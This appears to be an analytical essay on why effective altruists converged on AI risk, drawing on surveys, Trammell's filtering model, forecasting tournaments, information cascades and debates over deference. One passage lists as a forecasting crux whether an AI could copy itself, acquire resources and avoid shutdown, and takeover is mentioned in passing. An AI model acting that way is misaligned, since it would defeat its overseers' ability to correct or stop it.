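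The link between engagement and support for longtermist causes may partly reflect how people judge their own engagement. The survey gives leading an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation as examples of the highest level. A commenter, Grayden, objected that members who care about global health often work elsewhere or earn money to donate, and so count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but said the pattern also appears with other measures. For example, respondents who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge favour longtermist causes more than those who haven't.

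Effective altruism's leaders have met annually since 2016, when the meeting was called the Leaders Forum, according to the EA Forum's page *Leaders Forum*. Critics complained that the attendees' views didn't match the EA Survey. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours responded in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* (2020) by comparing the leaders with the roughly 450 people who had given themselves the top engagement score in the 2019 EA Survey. Forty-eight percent of this group named a longtermist cause as the most important, and the leaders wanted to give such causes 54 percent of resources. For near-term causes, both figures were 24 percent. Members in the middle of the engagement scale most often chose global poverty, at 30 percent, or climate change, at 20 percent. Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people fairly well, and that the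 main gap was between this core and everyone else.

Todd noted that the two surveys asked different questions, and that people who think AI is the top cause might still want to spend only a third of the money on it. Todd also suggested that the comparison might be circular. Working at an EA organisation is a sign of high engagement, and people who aren't already longtermists may find it hard to get such a job. The organisers of the leaders' meeting also choose whom to invite, and Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum: Survey on EA priorities*, conceded that the event "did skew longtermist".

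Results from these meetings have varied a good deal. Between 2019 and 2024, the average share for global health rose from about 11 to 16 percent and the share for farm animals from about 10 to 15 percent, while AI's share stayed about the same. But in 2023, the 41 invitees who answered wanted 47 percent of the community's work to go towards reducing existential risk from AI, compared with 27 percent in 2024. Some of that drop occurred because the 2024 form listed community building separately. The 2024 organisers had also chosen people with branding and funding decisions in mind. I wouldn't read the drop as leaders losing interest in AI, because in groups this small a few different invitations can change the average.

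Leaders also disagree among themselves. In 2024 their individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 percent of resources. On average they leaned slightly against giving AI safety more promotion than other EA ideas.

### Changed minds or changed membership

Engaged members may care more about AI because they were persuaded or because people who didn't prioritize it left, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. Suppose 100 people join the movement and 30 of them put AI first. If everyone stays and 20 of the other 70 change their minds, half of the group puts AI first. If nobody changes their mind but 40 of the 70 leave, half of the group again puts AI first, 30 out of 60. Concern about AI may also lead to engagement, since people who arrive worried about AI may become more involved because more of the jobs and events suit them.

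Data that followed the same people from the day they joined, including those who later left, would distinguish these explanations. Persuasion would appear as 20 conversions and no departures, and selection as the departure of 40 people who didn't put AI first. If members' views affect their engagement, their views on arrival would predict how involved they later became. The data still wouldn't show whether someone converted because of an argument, trust in other people or a wish for approval. To learn that, researchers would also need to ask members for their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe from the arguments alone.

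The nearest thing to such a study is small and old. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had taken the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Thirty-six of them (19.6 percent) moved AI into the top or near-top group, and seven (3.8 percent) moved it out. Nine moved global poverty into that group and 17 moved it out. So some members did change their minds about AI, mostly in its favour. But the comparison leaves out anyone who had drifted away and didn't take the second survey.

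Members' recollections also suggest that much of the support for longtermist causes comes from people who first prioritised something else. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42 percent of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Of those, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty, and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future. When respondents had to choose a single broad cause, 55 percent of those who picked the long-term future had switched causes since joining, while 84 percent of those who picked global poverty had never switched.

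In the 2020 edition, members' priorities were more closely related to how engaged they were than to how many years they had been involved. Long-standing members mostly did not differ clearly from newcomers at the same level of engagement, as they should if contact with the movement steadily converted people. This fits better with sorting than with gradual conversion, but it is only suggestive, because a keen newcomer might read all the main arguments and be persuaded by them in a few months.

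People inside the movement also have conflicting impressions. In the discussion of Todd's post, one commenter thought members' views had moved closer to their leaders' more because dissenters left than because people changed their minds. Another knew many more people who had become longtermists than had left over longtermism, but active members mostly meet those who stayed, so whom they know is a poor guide. A third commenter might have looked like a convert from the outside but remained agnostic about longtermism and had put the community's preferences ahead of their own.

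Selection can also happen before people join. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people from December 2023 to January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked whether respondents would still have got involved if the movement hadn't been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Elsey and Moss report that 57.2 percent thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5 percent thought it more likely that they would not have. Most respondents also said the movement's ideas had attracted them more than its specific causes.

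If people judge themselves correctly, a movement can lose a substantial minority of its potential recruits because of the causes it supports. Their guesses may be poor, because nobody had to make the decision they were asked about. The question also misses people who looked at effective altruism, didn't find their cause and never came back, who would matter most for measuring selection.

### Predicting what others think

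Members can be wrong about one another's views. AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), tested this in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). It recruited about 250 effective altruists through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Participants had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and AE Studio donated $40 to charity for each of them. It surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers separately and left them out of the EA group.

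Participants rated, on a scale from one to five, how promising they found each cause and how promising they thought the community found it. On average, they expected the community to rate AI risk and existential risk at 4.43, but the actual average was 3.84. Participants themselves rated both global health and animal welfare higher than AI.

Participants also answered questions about the movement's shift towards longtermism. In its write-up, AE Studio reported that about 25 percent approved, while participants had predicted more than 40 percent. In a later comment, its researchers put approval nearer 30 percent, with about 35 percent disapproving and the rest neutral. About 25 percent thought longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus.

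Participants assumed that other members were keener on AI than they were themselves. People more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Participants also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much other members valued intelligence compared with traits such as work ethic. The alignment researchers wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, but they predicted very accurately which kinds of alignment research their colleagues thought promising.

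AE Studio described members as lukewarm about longtermism. In a long exchange below *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, Moss disagreed and thought members were divided, with one camp in favour and another against. Moss cited the EA Survey, which had reached more than 500 people working for EA organisations and more than 800 working directly on a cause. Both groups put AI and biosecurity at the top. Moss also objected to the word "promising", because a person can call every cause promising and the word suggests something young and undeveloped, whereas a question about resources makes people choose. Moss added that someone could favour longtermist causes and still feel neutral about the movement's shift towards them, perhaps because the movement had handled it badly.

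AE Studio replied that its survey covered only active members and asked a different question, but it accepted that the EA Survey was a better basis for decisions about priorities. It later changed its heading, which had referred to "lukewarm views", to say that members were not collectively aligned. The claim that active members find AI less promising than global health can't be used to describe the movement's priorities. Both sides agreed that a significant minority thinks the movement has gone too far towards AI and longtermism.

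The finding about predictions is more reliable. Moss's doubts about wording apply less to it, since participants predicted answers to the same question they had answered themselves. The sample is a larger concern. AE Studio asked participants to predict the views of the whole community, then compared their guesses with the answers of a group that excluded alignment researchers, who presumably rate AI highly. That omission can't easily explain the whole gap, because even if every alignment researcher gave AI a five, they would have to make up just over half of the community to raise the average from 3.84 to 4.43.

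Other biases in who answered could explain more of the gap. AE Studio noted that participants' guesses about the movement resembled the EA Survey's results from 2020. The guesses may therefore have been about right, and the 250 participants may have been less interested in AI as a cause than most members.

The comparison of percentages is weaker still. Participants rated how far they agreed that the community as a whole viewed the shift positively, rather than estimating how many members approved of it. If everyone correctly believed that 60 percent of members approved, all of them might agree with that statement, and the result would look like a prediction of 100 percent. AE Studio suggested that a future survey could ask people to predict the full spread of answers, which would solve this. A good test would put that question to a large sample like the EA Survey's and compare the predictions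 with the sample's actual answers.

My best guess is that active members overestimate their peers' enthusiasm for AI, but by less than AE Studio's figures suggest.

### How a misjudged consensus keeps itself going

Members can misjudge each other's views for years. In one form of this, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately doubt a view but believe that most others accept it.

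In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 put AI first and 60 don't. If 80 percent of those who put AI first talk openly about their priorities, perhaps because they work on AI, and only 20 percent of the others do, then 32 people speak up for AI and 12 for something else. That means 73 percent of those who speak up put AI first. Anyone who assumes that the quiet members think like the talkative ones will overestimate support for AI by 33 percentage points.

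The 12 outspoken doubters now seem to be a small minority, and some may decide that arguing isn't worth the trouble. If six of the 12 go quiet, 32 of the 38 people still speaking, or 84 percent, favour AI. People who join the following year find a group that appears close to unanimous, so the doubters among them are likely to keep quiet from the start. Their silence adds to the appearance of agreement that the next newcomers see. The original 60 may not have changed their views at all during this time.

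Some doubters will instead conclude that so many thoughtful people are probably right. If 20 of the 60 change their minds for that reason, 60 percent of the group will privately put AI first, so the mistaken impression of the group will have become more accurate. This new agreement is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because it arose partly from members misjudging what others believed.

AE Studio's survey didn't measure who speaks and who stays quiet, so it can't show that doubters' silence shaped members' impressions of what others believe. AE Studio offered a simpler explanation, that members infer each other's views from where funding goes. Participants' predictions matched the priorities of large funders such as Open Philanthropy better than they matched participants' own ratings. Members could also get the same impression from conference programmes or news coverage, even if no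 doubters held back. The evidence for silence in these sources is anecdotal. One commenter on Todd's post suspected that some people had felt they had to appear to hold longtermist views, or act on them, to keep their access to the community.

A misjudged consensus is also fairly easy to correct. If the doubters in the imaginary group spoke as often as everyone else, 40 percent of the voices would favor AI, matching its true share of opinion. An anonymous survey can also correct the misjudgment, provided that members read the results and believe the respondents are typical.

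## How long arguments filter out people who disagree

An anonymous survey can show what members believe, but not whether they are right. Most people in EA who know the case for AI risk in detail accept it, and a newcomer might reasonably treat that as a reason to accept it too. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains how the same pattern could arise for almost any claim, true or false.

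### A case heard in rounds

Trammell imagines people coming across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments. Each person judges the strength of the round with some random error, and the errors average out to zero. Anyone who finds the round too weak stops there. The others say what still bothers them, a believer answers with a second round, and the process repeats.

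Suppose 1,000 people start, and 70 percent of those who hear each round accept it.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |

Of the 343 people who heard everything, about 240, or 70 percent, believe the claim. They make up only 24 percent of the 1,000 who started. If all 1,000 had heard all four rounds, and believing the claim meant accepting every one, there would still be about 240 believers, but they would be a minority of the people who heard everything.

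The believers have understandable reasons to feel secure. Of the 760 people who reject the claim, 657 (86 percent) never heard the whole case, so believers are right to complain that most critics haven't engaged with the arguments. Each critic's objection also looks wrong to most people who heard the round it concerns, since 70 percent of them accepted that round. A believer can consider the objections one at a time, find that each is a minority view, and overlook that three-quarters of the original group had an objection. Believers also tend to overrate the arguments, because people who underrated them were more likely to leave.

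In this example, only luck determines who stays. Real people also differ in how readily they accept this kind of argument. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 have a 90 percent chance of accepting any round and the other 400 have a 40 percent chance. The first round again persuades 70 percent. By the fourth, the audience has shrunk to about 463, nearly all from the receptive group, and 87 percent of them accept it. The same round would persuade only 70 percent of the original 1,000. Later arguments seem to work better, even if they are no stronger, because most of the less receptive people have already left.

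### How much informed agreement is worth

This filtering is not evidence against AI risk. A true claim also loses people this way, because some of them will misjudge a good argument. Suppose a stronger case raises acceptance of each round from 70 to 80 percent. Belief then rises from 70 to 80 percent among people who hear all four rounds, and from 24 to 41 percent among everyone who started. Looking only at those who stayed therefore misses much of the information about how strong the case is, and the people who left are the hardest to find afterwards.

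How the rounds fit together also matters. If every step in the case has to hold, someone who has found one that fails can reasonably stop listening. But if the later rounds are separate arguments or answers to objections, a person who leaves early may miss the one that would have changed their mind.

The same filter operates in every technical field. Students who find the foundations of economics or chemistry unconvincing tend not to finish doctorates in them, so the people who know these subjects best mostly accept their foundations. Nobody concludes from this that chemistry is false, because chemists can point to reactions that turn out as they predicted. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way until it is too late, although shorter-term forecasts about AI can be, to some extent. According to a forum post sharing Trammell's essay, the problem is worst where only a few people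 can do the best work. Outsiders then struggle to tell a small group that has understood something important from one that is mistaken because of who stayed in it.

Critiques of AI risk filter their readers too. Someone who finds the first critique weak is unlikely to read five more, so the people who know the critical literature best may be mostly sceptics. They can complain that believers haven't engaged with the arguments, just as fairly as believers can say the same of sceptics.

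To measure how much the filter matters, researchers could pick people at random and show them the full case on both sides. Trammell expects most would not be persuaded of the unusual claim. The closest thing to this test is a pair of studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and judge predictions. The institute brought together people who disagreed about AI and had them try to change each other's minds.

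### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 of them experts and 89 superforecasters, according to a summary co-written by Bridget Williams. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained their reasoning and discussed it in teams. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Predicting others' forecasts was a substitute for accuracy on questions that nobody can score for decades.

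The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. Individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, according to a comment below *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

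Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) calls this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where they won't soon be proved wrong. The paper notes that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how much long-run risk from AI others would predict, much as the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey overestimated how promising other members found AI.

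That evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from AI far more capable than today's would also give unremarkable short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This may be weak evidence of their judgement. People tend to assume that others share their views (the false consensus effect), which helps those with low estimates predict the others' forecasts in a group where most estimates are low.

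The tournament had a serious weakness as a test of Trammell's model, because it also filtered its participants. The organisers advertised for participants in an EA Forum post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the gap between the groups partly reflects who was willing to spend months discussing existential risk.

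Participants who replied to the announcement mostly blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. This participant also never felt connected to their team, which was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

### Eight weeks of argument

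Some readers of the results asked, like Trammell, whether the participants had engaged with the arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. The institute designed its next study partly to test this objection. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

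The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

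Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
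|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates. Five raised them, four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. Differences this small may mean nothing, given that in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages.

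Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate had little to do with most of these changes. Three cited the response to AI from governments and the public, which had grown after GPT-4's release. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another had come to think AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

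The participants still disagreed after all this, and a lack of exposure to the arguments can't easily explain why. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned participants each gave an account of the other group's view that closely matched what that group wrote. Some participants still felt that the other group misunderstood them, and the researchers acknowledged that real understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

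The result fits Trammell's expectation that most people who hear out a long case against their inclination will remain unpersuaded. It is weak support, though, because the institute had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, and they had already been through one tournament without coming to believe that AI was a likely cause of extinction. A random sample would presumably include more people whom the arguments could persuade. The concerned participants had been filtered for the opposite view, and the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade them either.

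### Why the two sides stayed apart

The researchers looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 33 that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

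The two groups differed more about timing than about whether AI would ever be dangerous. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. So "sceptic" is a misleading label for some of them, such as the one who said that a 1 percent risk was a high risk.

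The disagreement rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups also disagreed about whether human extinction or human survival requires many separate things to happen, a dispute that Violet Hour had described.

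The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were much use for forecasting. People who distrust long arguments will leave them early, whatever the subject, so those who reach the end will mostly be people who trust such arguments, like the 600 receptive people in the second example. Their agreement partly reflects a shared attitude to reasoning, so finding another hundred people with the same attitude would add little evidence. That attitude may still be the right one, and the sceptics' caution could make them slow to recognise an unprecedented danger.

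Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers suspected that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, but they couldn't rule out conformity. They later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### Newcomers and new evidence

People with little previous exposure are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

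The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This could be because experts had already heard the arguments or because they knew stronger counterarguments, but ten people are too few to tell which.

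The filter had also started working before Soares spoke. The audience's median estimate was already around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one, and anyone who left unimpressed before the second survey would be among them. In Trammell's model, doubters drop out as they learn more, so people who know the arguments well should be more worried. But familiarity made no clear difference to estimates before the talk, perhaps because even people new to the arguments had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

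Events have probably done more than debate to change the minds of experienced forecasters. The estimates from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both sides of the tournament had underestimated AI progress. The institute now regularly surveys a separate panel. One question asks how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave about nine months apart. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half.

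That fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that they expected real demonstrations to change their minds more than theory would. But the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so they are a different kind of group from the concerned participants, and a technology can be important without being deadly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimate is 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. People who read the same arguments in the same way could therefore still give risk estimates that differ fivefold, just because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

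## Relying on other people's judgement

Nobody is an expert on every part of the case for AI risk. Judging it takes some knowledge of how machine learning systems come to have goals, how fast they are improving, and how companies and governments would respond to a dangerous one. Turning that knowledge into a probability is a separate skill, and how much extinction matters compared with malaria is an ethical question. Someone can be good at machine learning research and poor at forecasting, or the reverse. Even people who work on AI risk full time therefore take large parts of the case on trust, and a donor who has only a weekend to study it takes most of it on trust.

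Deferring to other people helps when they know more, or when they know no more but make different mistakes. If ten people estimate a quantity and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically about three times as close to the truth as a single estimate, and with a hundred people it is ten times as close. Shared errors don't average out. If half of the variance in people's errors comes from something they have in common, such as an influential report they all read, averaging a hundred estimates removes less than a third of the typical error.

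Agreement can even justify more confidence than anyone in the group has. Suppose two people start at 50 percent on some claim, and each reaches 70 percent after studying separate evidence. Someone who trusts them both should combine the evidence and be about 84 percent confident. If the two studied the same evidence, that person should be only 70 percent confident. A listener who hears only the two figures can't tell whether 70 or 84 percent is right.

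### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people copy the choices of those before them, so later agreement adds no new evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described the effect in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described it independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their simplest model, people choose one after another between two options, such as working on AI safety or on something else. Both options are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private piece of evidence, which in this example points to the right option two times in three. People see what everyone before them chose but not why, and they flip a coin if the evidence is tied.

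Ann chooses first and follows her evidence, so she has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. Bob can infer her evidence from her choice. If Ann chose wrongly, there is a 1/3 chance that Bob's evidence is wrong too, and then he makes the same choice. If his evidence is right, it cancels hers and he flips a coin, which adds another 1/3 chance that he chooses wrongly. The chance that both choose wrongly is therefore 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9.

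Suppose Ann and Bob make the same choice. Ann's choice certainly reflects her evidence and Bob's probably reflects his, so together they favour that option by 5 to 2. If Carol's own evidence points the other way, it halves those odds to 5 to 4, and she still does best to copy them. She would have made the same choice whatever her evidence was, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol was. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their evidence cancels out and Carol relies on her own, as Ann did.

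| People who have chosen | Cascade on the right option | No cascade yet | Cascade on the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Many | 71% | 0% | 29% |

In the model, a wrong cascade eventually forms 2/7 of the time, or about 29 percent. People who ignored each other would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. If nine people instead reported their private evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 14 percent of the time. Everyone in the model reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in, but the group does badly because once people start copying, their choices no longer reveal their own evidence.

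An onlooker can make a much worse mistake by counting each matching choice as a separate piece of evidence. After a hundred such choices, the evidence is still only 5 to 2, but counting just ten of them this way would put the odds at 1,024 to 1.

The order in which people speak matters too. If Ann speaks first and is slightly better informed than the others, right 68 percent of the time, Bob copies her when his own evidence disagrees, instead of flipping a coin. Everyone else copies her too, so the whole group is right 68 percent of the time instead of 71. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), reviewing later research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this problem. Stubbornness can also help a group. If Bob overrates his own evidence and always follows it, the eventual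 chance of a wrong cascade falls from 29 to 24 percent.

Cascades break easily because so little evidence supports them. One new public fact, even one slightly weaker than a single person's private evidence, can make people consult their own evidence again. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, private evidence is right 75 percent of the time, and the chance that a group of 1,000 ends up in the right cascade rises from 81 percent to 98 percent if about ten pieces of public evidence arrive along the way. A mistaken consensus about how fast AI is improving should therefore not last long, since new models come out all the time, but one about whether AI will eventually kill everyone could last much longer.

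### Where members get their estimates

Effective altruists publish long arguments, rather than choosing one after another with their reasons hidden, and they can give a probability instead of a yes or no. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, strict cascades generally don't form when people can pick any value on a continuous scale and do better the closer they get to the right answer, because even weak private evidence then shifts their choice a little. Banerjee's model is an exception because only the exact answer earns anything, so people copy a number that might be exactly right instead of adjusting it. Many of the choices members see each other make are also between distinct options, such as which career to enter, rather than on a continuous scale.

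Early guesses can dominate a group's estimates even without a strict cascade. A commenter on the EA Forum post *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, with people announcing their guesses in turn:

guess = D × (average of the guesses so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. After a hundred guesses, the first person's observation still accounts for about 66 percent of the crowd's average if D is 90 percent, compared with 11 percent if D is 50 percent and 1 percent if nobody defers.

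In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quote AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, such as matching human abilities) had worked out their own. This likely leads to overconfidence, because others treat each quoted figure as an independent impression when most of what anyone knows about timelines may come from the same ten or so people.

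In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a follow-up survey by Clarke, which asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) report in *Deference on AI timelines* that respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and her "bio anchors" report forecast advanced AI by comparing the computing power used in training with biological benchmarks such as the human brain. Next came the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and the bio anchors report in a single cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Agreement among these three people is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached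 their views independently.

The survey probably understates deference. People who named someone outside the main clusters may have picked a person who defers to Cotra or Yudkowsky. Commenters also suspected that respondents liked to think they had their own view, even in an anonymous survey, and one suggested reading the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. Another reader said that forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo had heavily influenced even opinions that felt independent. Anyone could take the survey, and people with their own views may have been keener to do so. The answers also date from before ChatGPT, so the people named most often may have changed.

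Estimates that people have adjusted towards someone else's view can mislead those who hear them. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie study a claim separately and arrive at 80, 40 and 40 percent, an average of 53 percent. Adam announces 80. Beatrice and Charlie hear him, and each splits the difference and announces 60. A newcomer who averages the three announcements gets 67 percent. The newcomer has counted Adam's opinion twice, even though nobody lied and Beatrice and Charlie had good reason to take Adam seriously.

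### How much to defer

Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, gave the most demanding answer in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argued that in nearly all cases, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other person equally well placed to judge.

Lewis imagined two equally reliable people who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have shared all their reasons, one is 80 percent confident that it is and the other 40 percent. A bystander who knows only their estimates and that they are equally reliable should say 60 percent. Lewis thought they should both say 60 too, since neither has grounds to think the other is more likely to be mistaken. The person at 80 percent can't cite the leaves as a reason to stay there, because that estimate already takes the leaves into account. When experts are available, an amateur's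 opinion should count for almost nothing, just as someone with an atomic clock has no use for a sundial. Finding a bias among the experts doesn't change this unless the amateur is less biased and isn't worse in some other way.

Lewis also complained that effective altruists and rationalists overruled outside experts too readily but deferred almost without question to a few "thought leaders" of their own. The EA Survey found that members who rate AI highly tend to reject deference to mainstream experts, which fits the first half of his complaint. Clarke's survey gives some support to the second half.

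Yudkowsky took the opposite side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which opens with the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*. He objected to modesty, which LessWrong's page on *Modest Epistemology* describes as trusting average opinion over your own even when you have strong arguments. He did not object to humility, which the page describes as expecting to be fallible.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that modesty discards information. A modest person decides how far to trust their own reasoning by asking how often people who think they reason well are right. Yudkowsky applied the same rule to sleep. People spend about a third of their lives asleep and usually think they are awake when they dream, so the rule implies that everyone should now assign a 33 percent chance to being asleep. But people who are awake have much better evidence that they are awake than the rule takes into account, even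 though a dreamer could claim the same. He also pointed out that most people believe in God, so an atheist who leaves believers' opinions out of the average is already relying on personal judgement about whose views count.

Yudkowsky did defer when experience gave him a reason to. He once spent two months with his colleague Anna Salamon on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, though Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise a session. The script failed, and after that he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons, even though an outsider judging by reputation would have sided with him. In the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he called both modesty and immodesty bad rules of thumb, because people who use them to fix a real problem tend to overcorrect.

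One commenter replied with evidence from forecasting tournaments, where careful combinations of many forecasts beat almost every individual forecaster. The commenter also invited Yudkowsky to enter one. The tournament results are good evidence for modesty about questions that will be answered in the next few years, but weaker evidence for modesty about extinction, because nobody can yet tell which forecasters are good at predicting it.

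A modest person also has to decide who the experts are. Lewis gave the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Lewis gave less weight to philosophers of religion, who mostly believe in God, because believers are more likely to enter the field. The same problem arises with AI safety researchers, as Trammell's model of filtering shows. A modest person in 2023 could have trusted the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament or the concerned group in the study that followed, whose estimates of the risk were about 50 times higher. Choosing between those groups requires a view about AI, theoretical arguments or forecasting, so even Lewis's rule leaves much to personal judgement.

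### Deferring to Yudkowsky

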